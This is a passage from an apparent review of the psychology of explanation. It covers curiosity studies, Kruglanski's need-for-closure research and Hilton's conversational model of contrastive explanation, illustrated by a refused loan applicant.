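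People would not have posted those questions unless they were already curious, so Liquin and Lombrozo's second study, with 187 people, included added questions that hardly anyone would ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. They built these from a database of facts about animals. The results were much the same. The triggers also fell into three clusters: expected learning, learning that carries over, and surprise and novelty. Individually, the clusters accounted for 20, 18 and 6 per cent of the variation in curiosity.

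The third study had two parts and compared "why" questions with questions about plain facts. In the first part, 234 people rated either new questions from the same forum or trivia questions. Expected learning again came well ahead for the "why" questions, at 31 per cent. In the second part, 251 people rated questions that Reddit users had asked about pictures, such as why only one of two dogs on a snowy hill was on a leash. Surprise and novelty did best, at 23 per cent, against 19 for expected learning and 6 for learning that carries over. Surprise may therefore matter as much as expected learning when people meet something unfamiliar. Liquin and Lombrozo had predicted that learning that carries over would matter more for explanations than for facts, but in the picture study, usefulness and the hope of finding a pattern predicted curiosity about facts better than curiosity about explanations.

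The studies gave little support to two philosophical theories of when people need an explanation. One holds that the need arises when a fact does not fit a person's understanding of the world, which is close to the account in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. Across the three studies, with the other triggers held constant, people were slightly less curious about facts that did not fit than about facts that did. This is weak evidence against the theory, because Liquin and Lombrozo measured fit with a single rating, and misfit might still determine whether a question occurs to someone.

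All 867 participants in the three studies rated both their curiosity and their expectations within a few minutes. Feeling curious about a question may itself lead someone to report that the answer would teach them a lot. The choice of answers in the first study is a better test because it records what people did. Adding expectations raised the explained share of the variation in these choices only from 5 to 9 per cent. Expected learning made a separate contribution to the choices but expected usefulness did not, so the case for expected learning is firmer.

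### Picky with a purpose

Lombrozo and Liquin later turned these findings into a hypothesis they call "picky with a purpose". According to this hypothesis, seeking and giving explanations often helps people learn because they are choosy about which explanations they seek and accept. They spend their limited time on questions whose answers are likely to be useful. A cook, for example, may wonder why a piecrust is soggy, but not why the kitchen clock shows 1:37.

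This hypothesis could be empty, depending on what "useful learning" means. If it means any learning at all, the baker's reply about the crust counts even if the cook learns only how loudly the baker speaks. If it means the kind of information that makes people prefer some explanations to others, the hypothesis is circular, because it defines useful learning by the preferences it is supposed to explain. Lombrozo and Liquin admit this danger, so they restrict the claim to learning how or why the explanandum came about and leave people's preferences out of the definition.

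The restriction removes the circularity from the definition, but participants' ratings can reintroduce it. If people judge how much they would learn partly by how curious they feel, curiosity and expected learning will be correlated whatever purpose curiosity serves. To avoid this, researchers have to measure how much there is to learn without asking the participants.

### Comparing curiosity with a formal model

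In the first experiment of Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo's *Quantifying Curiosity* (2020), 101 people watched miners dig 50 times in two mines, and each dig produced either gold or rocks. Participants knew that on 30 per cent of the digs a bandit stole the gold and left only rocks. After each dig, they rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

The researchers used a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities after every result, to calculate what an ideal observer would have believed. In a mine that gives gold 90 per cent of the time when the bandit stays away, rocks can come from the bandit, with a probability of 0.3, or from a bad dig, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. After seeing rocks, the observer should put the chance that the bandit came at 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or 81 per cent, which leaves about 0.7 bits of uncertainty. If the mine gives gold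 only half the time, the chance is 46 per cent and the uncertainty is almost a full bit. Rocks from the good mine are more surprising but leave less to find out about the bandit, so the experiment could separate surprise from expected learning.

The model calculated four quantities for each dig: surprise, uncertainty about the bandit, uncertainty about how often the mine gives gold, and how much the observer could expect to learn about the mine from an answer about the bandit. Together, the four accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in curiosity. The two measures of expected information gain, one about the bandit and one about the mine, accounted for 32.5 per cent alone. In a second experiment, with 99 people, the figures were 31 and 30 per cent.

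The result supports the learning view without relying on what people said they expected to learn. But an answer about the bandit removes all uncertainty about the bandit, so the present uncertainty and the expected gain are the same number. We therefore can't tell from these data whether people were responding to what they didn't know or to what they might learn. Also, anyone who sees gold knows that the bandit stayed away, so some of the fit may only reflect that people are not curious about a question they can already answer.

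The two experiments also gave different results about what people wanted to learn. In the first, the best predictor was expected learning about the mine, and in the second it was expected learning about the bandit. *A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity* reports a much larger test of the same kind, with 848 adults in its first two studies. Their curiosity was more closely related to how much they would learn about the immediate question than to broader learning goals, surprise or uncertainty. This is a difficulty for the learning view, which holds that people explain in order to gain knowledge they can use elsewhere. Perhaps they gain such knowledge as a by-product of answering a series of narrow questions.

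### Newer evidence on expected learning

In *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity* (2024), Liquin and Lombrozo argue, against a model based on novelty, that learning is primary in explaining curiosity. They imagine someone who notices an unknown flag outside a neighbour's house and forgets to look it up. The next day the flag is no longer new, but its meaning is still uncertain, so a theory based on novelty predicts less curiosity and a theory based on uncertainty predicts the same amount. They argue that novelty, surprise and uncertainty all matter because each is an imperfect sign that there is something useful to learn. They also cite several studies in which curiosity rose and fell with learning progress, which is how fast a person's predictions are improving.

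There is also some support for the idea that usefulness drives curiosity. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths proposed that curiosity makes people's knowledge more valuable in the situations they expect to meet. In 2022, they and Lombrozo reported that people became more curious about information when it was made to seem more useful, which is better evidence than a correlation between the two.

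However, curiosity does not seem to depend on weighing all the costs and benefits. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, the effort people expect an answer to take does not affect how curious they are. People also do not need to estimate their future learning to be curious. *The Curious U* reviews theories that trace curiosity to progress, uncertainty, familiarity or expectancy, and concludes that all of them can explain the curved relation between what people know and how curious they are. A person who follows a simple cue such as "I nearly know this" may therefore behave much like one who works out the expected gain.

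### What the refused applicant would want to know

On this view, the applicant's interest in an explanation depends on what she thinks it will teach her. If several explanations seem possible, she will want to know which is right. If she is wrongly sure that the missed payment was to blame, she may not ask, and a bank that explains only when asked will not correct her. The view therefore does not support the idea that people always need to understand decisions about them. It predicts a temporary state that lasts only as long as the person has a question, which is the weakest of the four senses of "need".

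She should prefer an answer that names both deductions to one that names only the change of job, and she should prefer either answer to the empty letter. If the larger mine study is a guide, she will care more about why the bank refused her than about how its scoring system works in general. She should become more interested in general rules if she expects to borrow again. Learning that most lenders count a recent missed payment would then be more useful to her than learning that this bank's limit is 600 points. If she doesn't plan to borrow again, she should want to know less, though she may still want some explanation.

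These predictions go well beyond the evidence. Most of the questions in Liquin and Lombrozo's studies concerned science and everyday objects, and few were personal. The studies found that people were no more curious about bad facts than good ones, but questions about pencils and ice cubes are a poor test of that. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, propose that people also seek out information they like thinking about and avoid information they don't. An applicant who suspects that the refusal was her own fault may leave the bank's explanation unopened, even if she could learn a lot from it.

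## The view that people want an answer in order to end uncertainty

People sometimes seek an explanation because they want to stop wondering. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has studied this motive, the need for cognitive closure, since the early 1980s. If the refused applicant hopes to learn something, she will prefer the answer that tells her most, but if the open question itself bothers her, any answer she can believe will do, and she may lose interest as soon as she has one.

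### Why thinking has to stop somewhere

Kruglanski's work on closure grew out of his lay epistemic theory, an account of how ordinary people come to treat something as known. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, points out that the search for evidence has no natural end. The applicant could ask the bank for its reasons, then for the records behind them, then for the research behind its rules. She has to stop somewhere in order to decide what to do. But if she stops while she still feels she has missed something important, she will not trust her conclusion enough to act on it. Kruglanski suggests that people can escape this difficulty by closing their minds. They come to feel that they know, and this feeling lets them stop searching. If they later think a mistake would have serious consequences, they can often reopen the question.

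On this view, everyone closes their mind many times a day and couldn't manage otherwise. Kruglanski writes mostly about the harm this does, such as prejudice and failed negotiations, partly because the failures of a mental process tend to show how it works.

The theory covers questions of every kind, not just "why" questions. Kruglanski's examples include an air traveller who wants to know her departure gate and a computer user who wants to know how a program works. Only the computer user wants an explanation. So even strong evidence for a need for closure would not show that people need explanations in particular.

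### Any answer or a particular answer

Kruglanski distinguishes wanting any firm answer (nonspecific closure) from wanting a particular one (specific closure). A college admissions officer who looks up a candidate's test score just needs to know what it is, while the candidate's mother wants it to be high. People can also want to avoid any firm answer or a particular one, so there are four motives in all, and the candidate could have any of them.

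| | Wants to reach it | Wants to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Any firm answer | She wants to know why the bank refused her, whatever the reason | She and her husband disagree about who forgot the card payment, and she would rather leave the matter open |
| A particular answer | She wants to hear that the bank made a mistake | She does not want to hear that she was to blame |

Kruglanski and other psychologists use "the need for closure", without further description, to mean the desire for any firm answer. Because this desire favours no particular conclusion, it biases people only towards whichever answer they meet first, whereas people who want a particular answer are biased towards that one. Kruglanski cites a 1992 study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, who found evidence that people stop examining information early if it supports the conclusion they prefer and go on longer if it does not.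 An applicant who wants the bank to be at fault would therefore accept a report of a computer error at once, but would look hard for flaws in a report that blamed her missed payment.

Kruglanski says that nobody knowingly adopts a belief they consider false, and even people who want closure, or "any firm answer", need some evidence before they can feel they have it. They differ from other people in how little evidence is enough, and he thinks they are usually unaware of this. Someone who settles a question early and someone who puts it off for weeks may both feel that they considered about the right amount of information, so researchers can't identify people with a strong need for closure by asking them whether they thought for long enough.

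### What makes the need stronger or weaker

According to Kruglanski, the need for closure grows with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one, and weakens with the benefits of leaving the question open and the drawbacks of settling it.

A deadline raises the need for an answer because a person who has one can act in time. Noise, tiredness, alcohol and dull tasks raise it because they make thinking harder or less pleasant, and a person who has an answer can stop thinking. The need should also rise when other people admire firm opinions, as some parents do, and when a person has to give a judgment and can't say "I don't know".

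The need falls when people fear a serious mistake, expect to justify their judgment to someone, or enjoy the problem. Kruglanski's example of enjoyment is a statistician who is asked a simple question and becomes absorbed in a long analysis, to the annoyance of the person who asked. The need also falls when every possible answer is risky. Someone whose two friends have quarrelled may avoid deciding who is right, because either decision could end a friendship.

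If people trust a source completely, fear of being wrong may lead them to accept its answer straight away instead of considering others. A naturally careful applicant who believes that a bank's computer cannot make mistakes might still accept its first explanation.

Kruglanski describes a scale that runs from a strong desire for closure to an equally strong desire to avoid it, and he places whole cultures at different points on it. He quotes the sociologist Donald Levine on traditional Java, where people consider it rude to come straight to the point and conduct their business through long, indirect courtesies. This part of the theory is a problem for anyone who cites Kruglanski as evidence of a universal need for answers.

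### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster trace the effects of the need for closure to two tendencies. The first is urgency, the desire to reach closure as soon as possible, which leads people to seize on the first answer that promises it. The second is permanence, the desire to keep closure for as long as possible, which leads them to freeze on that answer. Both tendencies follow from the assumption that people with a strong need for closure find it unpleasant to lack an answer, so they seize on one to end that feeling and freeze on it to keep the feeling from returning.

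The same motive can make a person look open-minded when seizing and closed-minded when freezing. Kruglanski argues that the difference depends on whether the person already has a firm opinion. Somebody who badly wants closure will listen eagerly to almost anyone before forming a firm opinion, but will then resist every argument against it. He expects such people to be obedient followers on new subjects and very obstinate opponents on subjects they have already made up their minds about.

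He predicts the reverse for people who want to avoid closure. They should welcome new information when the evidence begins to point to a definite conclusion, because it may unsettle that conclusion. They should show little interest in new information while the evidence is still vague.

The theory of learning in the previous section predicts different behaviour. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her change of job counted against her. If she wants to learn, she will ask whether anything else did, because she still can't tell whether the change of job was enough by itself. If she wants closure, she will probably stop asking, because she already has an adequate answer.

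In a 1988 study, Kruglanski and Ofra Mayseless found a related difference in the questions people ask. Their participants had to judge whether a person belonged to a certain profession, such as architecture. People with a strong need for closure tended to ask about features typical of architects, such as creativity. People who wanted to avoid closure preferred questions that would separate architects from members of some other profession. Asking about creativity does not help to tell an architect from a painter, because painters are creative too, but asking about mathematical ability does. The people who most wanted an answer therefore chose questions that were worse at finding the right one. Kruglanski's explanation is that they had not considered other professions that the person might belong to.

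People who think of fewer alternatives should feel surer of the one they choose. Kruglanski reports that they do, in studies that raised the need for closure with time pressure, noise, boring tasks or instructions that praised clear-cut opinions. He proposes that people become confident because they never considered the alternatives, rather than dismissing alternatives because they are already confident. If he is right, people's sense of understanding may be strongest when they have examined the question least.

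David Houghton and Frank Kardes found something similar in business forecasts. Their participants estimated the market shares of HON Industries and several competitors, and then learned that HON was changing its spending on research or the size of its sales force. Market shares add up to 100 per cent, so if HON's share goes up, the combined share of its competitors has to go down. People with a high need for closure were more likely than others to change their estimate for HON without making matching changes for the competitors. This mistake was less common with seven competitors than with three, perhaps because a long list is harder to ignore.

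### First impressions under time pressure

If people seize on early information and freeze on what it suggests, the order in which they learn things about a stranger should affect what they think of the stranger. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information counts for more than equally relevant later information. In the classic case, reported in 1946, Solomon Asch read people a list of a person's traits and found that they formed a better impression if the good traits came first.

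Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, used the primacy effect to test the theory. Their three experiments involved 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. In the experiment on first impressions, they put some participants under time pressure, which should raise the need for closure, and told some that they would have to account for their judgments, which should lower it. As predicted, time pressure strengthened the primacy effect and accountability weakened it.

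Another of the experiments applied the same idea to estimates of probability. Suppose a borrower has a 90 per cent chance of making each monthly payment on time, and each month is independent of the others. Her chance of making seven payments in a row on time is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. Most people guess too high, because they start from 90 per cent and do not adjust down far enough. Her chance of missing at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. Here people guess too low, because they start from the 10 per cent chance of missing a single payment and do not adjust up far enough. Psychologists call this anchoring. Kruglanski and Freund asked participants to compare events of these two kinds, and found that time pressure generally increased both errors while accountability reduced them. This result is a useful addition to the one on impressions because the two tasks have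 almost nothing in common except that people can settle on an early thought in both.

Time pressure is an imperfect test, however, because people in a hurry may neglect later information for lack of time, whether or not they want a quick answer. Kruglanski's group therefore raised the need for an answer in other ways. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* describes three more experiments, which again confirmed the predictions. Some used no time pressure, and in some the researchers told participants that a mistaken judgment would harm the person they were judging. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, Webster, Richter and Kruglanski studied students who had just sat a long final examination. These students showed a stronger primacy effect than students who were not tired, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held them accountable for their impressions.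 This suggests that the tired students could have used the later information but had not bothered to.

A test from outside the group gave more qualified support. In *Effects of psychological distance and need for cognitive closure on impression formation*, Tomić, Tonković and Ivanec measured people's need for closure and varied psychological distance, which is how remote the subject of a judgment feels. People showed a primacy effect when their need was high and the distance was large. When their need was low and the distance was small, they used all the information regardless of its order. A high need for closure may therefore not be enough by itself to produce a primacy effect.

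It is also unclear how large primacy effects are in general. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, part of a public record of replications, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found only a small one. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* reports a study in which 1,395 people watched videos of 200 others in ten situations and judged what they saw. The researchers had registered their analyses in advance and found no primacy effect. Kruglanski's theory is compatible with this result because it predicts a strong effect only in people who badly want closure, and viewers with plenty of time may not. But if early information has no special weight when people watch real behaviour, the experiments with written descriptions may be a poor guide to how people judge those they meet.

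### The mock-jury experiments

The strongest evidence for seizing and freezing comes from experiments on persuasion that Kruglanski, Webster and Klem published in 1993. They used a mock jury to test whether people who want closure listen eagerly when they have no firm opinion and resist persuasion once they have one.

People who want closure may resist an argument because they are freezing or because they are just stubborn. To tell which, the researchers had to find out what these people do when they have no opinion to defend.

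In his book, Kruglanski describes an experiment with 74 students. Each student was paired with another juror for what they believed was a study of how juries work. They thought the other juror was also a student, but that person was working for the researchers. The case was a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company. Half the students received the facts and a legal analysis that gave them good grounds for siding with one party. The other half received only the facts, so they had little more than a hunch. A noisy computer printer ran throughout for some students in each half and was off for the rest. The students wrote down their verdict and then discussed the case with the other juror, who always took the opposite side. The researchers measured how far the students moved towards that juror's verdict.

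| Average shift towards the other juror's verdict | Noisy printer | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a legal analysis | 1.48 | 3.04 |
| Students without one | 4.64 | 3.23 |

Printer noise cut the shift by about half among students who had read the legal analysis, but increased it by more than 40 per cent among those who had not. The students who had not read the analysis also spent less time arguing with the other juror when the printer was on.

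Having an opinion mattered mainly when noise made it unpleasant to think, so a researcher could easily have missed the effect. If we ignore the legal analysis and average each column, the shift is 3.06 with noise and 3.14 without, so noise seems to do nothing. If the researchers had tested only students in quiet rooms, they would have concluded that the legal analysis made hardly any difference.

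This reversal is the most distinctive prediction of Kruglanski's theory, which specifies in advance which group noise will make harder to persuade and which it will make easier. Few theories of motivation make predictions that are so easy to disprove. If noise simply made people irritable and stubborn, it should have reduced persuasion in both groups. If it made them too distracted to argue back, it should have increased persuasion in both.

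A more careful version of the distraction theory might still explain the result. Students who had read a legal analysis could repeat its arguments without much thought. The others had to invent their own, which is harder over the noise of a printer, so they gave in. On this explanation, the noise affected the students' ability to argue, not what they wanted.

A further experiment addressed part of this objection by leaving out the noise. The researchers instead used a questionnaire to find students with a high or low need for closure. Again, students with a high need argued more than the others and tended to shift less when they had a legal analysis, but argued less and shifted more when they didn't. Distraction can't explain this, although people with high scores might also differ from people with low scores in other ways.

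Iris Vermeir and her colleagues looked for the same change from seizing to freezing in shoppers. In a simulated shop, people repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine. The researchers treated a shopper's opinion as firm once the shopper had begun to follow a single rule, such as buying the cheapest brand, that they then kept to until the end. Shoppers with a high need for closure looked up more product information before this point than after it. Those with a low need showed no difference, and fewer of them ever settled on a rule. This is weaker evidence than the jury experiment, where the experimenters decided who would have a firm opinion. Vermeir's team inferred it from behaviour, and shoppers who have settled on buying the cheapest brand have less reason to read about the others, whatever their motives.

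If the jury results hold up, the effect of an explanation on the refused applicant will depend on what she believed before she read it. Suppose she is tired and wants the matter settled. She is likely to accept the first reason the bank offers if she has no idea why it refused her, but if she is already sure that the bank dislikes people who change jobs, even a much better explanation may not change her mind.

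### Measuring the need as a trait

Noise and deadlines raise the need for closure for a while, but Kruglanski also thinks that some people have more of it than others wherever they are. In 1994 he and Webster published a questionnaire to measure this difference, the Need for Closure Scale, in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). It has 42 items. People with high scores should show the need in five ways, or facets:

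- **Order:** they like a structured life and dislike disorder.
- **Predictability:** they want knowledge that holds in every situation, without exceptions.
- **Decisiveness:** they want to reach decisions quickly.
- **Discomfort with ambiguity:** they find it unpleasant not to know where they stand.
- **Closed-mindedness:** they do not want other opinions or conflicting evidence to challenge what they know.

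Webster and Kruglanski tested the scale by checking that groups they expected to differ scored differently, and that people with high scores behaved like people under noise or time pressure. Researchers have since used it in hundreds of studies.

In 1997 Steven Neuberg, Nicole Judice and Stephen West argued that the scale did not measure anything new, because it could not be told apart from an existing questionnaire, the Personal Need for Structure Scale. They also argued that it measured two separate things. Answers to the items on order, predictability, ambiguity and closed-mindedness tended to go together, but answers on decisiveness were unrelated to the rest. If so, a total score is misleading, because someone who loves order but can't make decisions could get the same total as someone who decides quickly but cares little about order. Neuberg and his colleagues suggested that decisiveness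 might correspond to seizing and the other four facets to freezing.

Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997), in *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*, accepted most of the facts but denied that they mattered. They replied that the two questionnaires should agree, since both were meant to measure the same need. They had never claimed that the scale had a single dimension, and they thought a total score could test the theory's predictions even if it had several. In their view, a scale should be judged by how well those predictions turn out.

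The reply on the overlap is fair. In *The Need for Closure and the Need for Structure*, Leone, Wallace and Modglin (1999) gave both questionnaires to two groups of undergraduates and found that the scores were strongly correlated, as one would expect of two measures of the same thing. The reply on dimensions is less convincing. Webster and Kruglanski had described the need as one underlying variable expressed in several ways, and a facet unrelated to the other four is poor evidence for that. The problem remained when Kossowska, Van Hiel and colleagues, including Kruglanski, tested 340 people in Poland, 623 in Flanders and 429 in Korea for *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002). Two broad factors again described the answers best.

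Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel found a better solution in 2007. They showed that the decisiveness items measured people's ability to reach closure rather than their desire for it. People may say that they usually make decisions quickly because decisions come easily to them. Someone who longs for an answer but agonises over every choice would have to say the opposite, and so would score low on a need they feel strongly. Roets and Van Hiel replaced the seven old items with six new ones about wanting to decide, which gave the scale a single dimension. Kruglanski and his colleagues later called it an "improved version of the scale".

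This correction raises a problem for earlier studies that used total scores from the original scale, as Houghton and Kardes did. A sixth of that scale's items measured the ability to decide easily, so the studies partly compared people on that ability. Since it had little to do with the other facets, it probably added noise more often than it produced false results.

Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, then shortened the scale because researchers had been cutting it down as they saw fit. Using several combined datasets totalling 1,584 people, they kept the three items from each facet that best reflected the overall need. The short scale had nearly the same correlations with other traits as the long one. When 93 people filled in the scale twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.79 on the short version and 0.87 on the long one,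 so both were fairly stable for a trait measure.

These comparisons make the short version look a little better than it is. Roets and Van Hiel took its 15 answers from people who had completed all 41 items, so the two scores came partly from the same answers and were bound to agree. They recommend testing the short version as a separate questionnaire.

### Need for cognition and intolerance of uncertainty

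The need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. It is easily confused with the need for closure, which is the desire to reach an answer, partly because researchers abbreviate both to NFC. People who score high on one should often score low on the other, since by Kruglanski's account people who enjoy a problem, like the statistician in his example, are in less of a hurry to end it. But someone can also be high or low on both. A detective may love hard cases and be unable to bear an unsolved one, and plenty of people neither enjoy thinking nor mind an open question.

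The applicant might enjoy working through a full account of the scoring system if she has a high need for cognition, but she might be happier with one clear sentence if she has a high need for closure.

Intolerance of uncertainty is a clinical psychology term for finding it very distressing that something bad might happen, however unlikely it is. It overlaps with the discomfort facet of the closure scale, and Leone and colleagues found that scores on that scale were strongly related to a similar trait, intolerance of ambiguity. Once they have an answer, somebody with a strong need for closure should seize on it and stop looking, whereas a chronic worrier may ask for reassurance, receive it, and ask again an hour later because no answer feels certain enough. If the applicant rings the bank four times to hear the same explanation, she has not settled on it as somebody with a strong need for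 closure would.

### How well the findings hold up

Most of the central experiments come from Kruglanski and his collaborators, and some of them were small. The jury experiment with the printer divided 74 students among four conditions, or about 18 in each. Small experiments can easily produce large differences by chance, and the reversal depends on two differences at once. But the questionnaire experiment found the same pattern without the printer's noise, and the primacy results recurred with time pressure, fatigue and questionnaire scores. Agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than several repeats of one method. The three experiments that followed in 1985 were not independent checks, however, because both researchers behind the 1983 paper also worked on them.

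No independent team appears to have published a direct replication (a repeat of the original procedure, as close as possible) of the 1983 or 1993 experiments. The studies by Tomić, by Houghton and Kardes, and by Vermeir tested related predictions with their own procedures.

Comparable studies have often failed to replicate, which gives some reason to worry. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) reviewed 36 projects in which many laboratories repeated one published experiment and pooled their data. Only four projects found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 27 failed completely. The effect was about as large as in the original study in just one project.

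Baumeister and colleagues suspect that researchers who repeat somebody else's experiment have little reason to make it absorbing, so participants pay less attention. As evidence, they note that many projects discarded 20 to 40 per cent of their participants, often for careless answers, and that in quite a few the experimental treatment did not have its intended immediate effect. They do not conclude that the original findings were false. Inattention would matter for the jury experiment, which depends on a student taking an argument with another juror seriously. Their suspicion is a reason to repeat that experiment carefully, but it can't replace the missing result.

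Newer work also casts doubt on the idea that people with a high need for closure resist information that contradicts them. Kemmelmeier (2015), in *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, studied the closely related need for structure, and argued that earlier experiments had not been well suited to revealing differences between people. In his own experiments, how well people remembered facts that contradicted their expectations, compared with facts that fitted them, depended on which kind was in the majority. He concluded that people with a high need for structure are not necessarily closed-minded.

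Henss and Pinquart (2023), in *Expectations do not need to be accurate to be maintained*, gave word riddles to 297 people, who then did better or worse than they had expected. After a disappointing result, those with a high need for closure were more inclined than others to lower their expectations, which is the opposite of freezing. They were also more inclined to change their behaviour to meet their original expectations next time. After a better result than expected, the need for closure made no such difference.

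Kruglanski's theory can explain this finding if the bad result had already shaken people's confidence in their abilities, so that they had no firm opinion left to freeze on and were seizing on a new one. But if researchers decide only afterwards whether a person's opinion was firm, they can describe every change of mind as seizing and every refusal to change as freezing, and no result could count against the theory. To test it, they have to establish beforehand how firm the opinion is, as Kruglanski, Webster and Klem did by choosing which students received the legal analysis.

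## The view that an explanation answers another person's question

On the conversational view, explaining is something one person does for another, and a good explanation tells the asker what they want to know and don't already know. The bank's reply to the refused applicant can therefore be true, and even end her uncertainty, without answering the question she had in mind. The psychologist Denis Hilton set out this view in a 1990 article, which built on a model he had published with Ben Slugoski four years earlier.

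### The contrast inside a question

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every "why" question contains a contrast, which the asker usually leaves unstated. Someone who asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan may want to know why it did not rely on conventional weapons. The usual answer is that taking one Pacific island after another would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Or they may want to know why the United States used the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 but not on North Korea in 1951. Then the answer might be that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. Replying that the country was at war answers neither question, because it was at war in all the cases being compared.

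A contrastive explanation explains why one thing happened rather than another by naming a cause that is present in one case and missing from the other. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same income and savings and changed jobs in the same month, but has never missed a payment. Suppose also that the bank approved the same loan for the applicant last June, when she had already missed the payment but still had her old job.

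| | Income and savings | Missed payment | Change of job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 650 | −40 | −30 | 580 | Refused |
| Neighbour now | 650 | 0 | −30 | 620 | Approved |
| Applicant last June | 650 | −40 | 0 | 610 | Approved |

If she asks "why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is the missed payment, not her change of job, because her neighbour changed jobs too. If she asks "why now and not last year?", the answer is the change of job, because the missed payment was already on her record last June. Both answers are true, but a bank that always reports the largest deduction would mention the missed payment both times, which wouldn't answer her second question.

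In both questions she compares her refusal with a decision the bank really made. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, call such contrasts bifactual, and those with an imaginary case counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change, so it relies on an imaginary case, such as one in which the applicant never missed the payment.

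### Choosing a cause when the question is just "why?"

People often ask why something happened without saying what they are comparing it with. Hilton and Slugoski argue in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986) that people then compare the event with what normally happens and pick out the abnormal condition that made the difference. Hilton gives the example of a train that crashes while carrying a heavy load at high speed over a bent rail. It would not have crashed if any one of these conditions had been different. But if trains normally go that fast with that much on board, people will say that the bent rail caused the crash and treat the speed and the load as background.

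What counts as abnormal about an applicant depends on whom she is compared with, even when the scoring system is the same. In a town where a large factory has just closed, most loan applicants will have changed jobs recently, so her missed payment stands out. In a town where nearly everyone misses a payment now and then, her recent change of job stands out instead.

Hilton and Slugoski tested their model on a pattern that Kelley's covariation model has trouble explaining. Participants read that Ralph trips over Linda when they dance, that almost everyone else trips over Linda, that Ralph trips over almost everyone else, and that he has almost always tripped over her in the past. Since the tripping happens whoever is dancing, these facts don't distinguish cases where it happens from cases where it doesn't. Participants still concluded that something was special about both Ralph and Linda,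 presumably that they are clumsy. When the same pattern described Sally buying something in a supermarket, participants concluded that nothing was special about her, the shop or the occasion.

According to Hilton, people add a fact the experimenters left out, which is what other people do with other partners or in other shops. Most couples trip only sometimes, so Ralph and Linda are unusual, but most shoppers buy something wherever they go. He thinks similar gaps explain why McArthur's participants in 1972 seemed to use consensus so little. She gave them only four of the eight combinations of facts they needed for a full comparison. When later researchers supplied all eight, people used consensus much as Kelley's model predicts.

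### What the asker already knows

Hilton also borrowed four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that what people say should be true, informative, relevant and clear. Hilton applied them to newspaper reports on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The answer is the seals if someone asks what was wrong with the design, but the cold if they ask what was wrong with the decision to launch. Both answers come from the same causal story, and neither will help a person who doesn't know that the rockets had rubber seals or that rubber stiffens in the cold.

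The rules can also conflict. Early in the investigation, it was safe to say that the cause was "something about the booster rocket", but this was too vague to be useful. Each more precise account was more informative but also more likely to be wrong. The bank's letter about the applicant's "overall credit profile" is an extreme case, since it could hardly be false but she learns nothing from it.

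In *Attribution in conversational context* (1993), Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations to what the other person knows. In the first experiment, speakers tended to name the necessary condition that the asker didn't know about. In the second, speakers explained the same event differently to askers who knew different things. If the applicant's letter already mentions the missed payment, a bank following this practice would tell her about the change of job, even though that lowered her score less.

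People can therefore reject an explanation that they still believe. If a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks, the hammer seems to explain it. If people learn that a factory tests all its watches this way, they are more likely to blame a fault in the glass. Yet when Hilton gave participants this information, they did not significantly change their belief that the watch broke because the hammer hit it. In a similar test, however, participants became less sure that a factory had caused a worker's lung cancer when he told them that the worker was a heavy smoker with a family history of the disease. So when people give an explanation a low rating, they may doubt it, or they may only think that it doesn't answer the question.

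### Reasons for acts and causes for events

In Hilton's model, either a loan officer's decision or a bent rail can be the condition that makes the difference. Bertram Malle argues that people explain the two differently. His *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (2003) separates two meanings of "attribution", inferring a trait from behaviour and explaining behaviour, and offers a theory of the second.

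In this theory, people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens, in *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, list five conditions for this judgment. The agent must want an outcome, believe that the act will bring it about, intend to act, have the skill to do it, and be aware of carrying out the intention. People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as when an officer sends a letter to the wrong address because he is tired. They explain intentional behaviour mainly by reasons, which are the beliefs and desires on which the agent based the act, as when the officer refuses a loan because he thinks the applicant will not repay it.

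People have two other ways to explain an intentional act. They can describe where the reasons came from, which Malle calls their causal history. The officer may have refused because he is a cautious man, though he need not have been thinking about his caution. They can also cite an enabling factor, which explains how he managed to do what he intended. He may have been able to refuse the loan because the bank lets junior officers do so without asking a manager.

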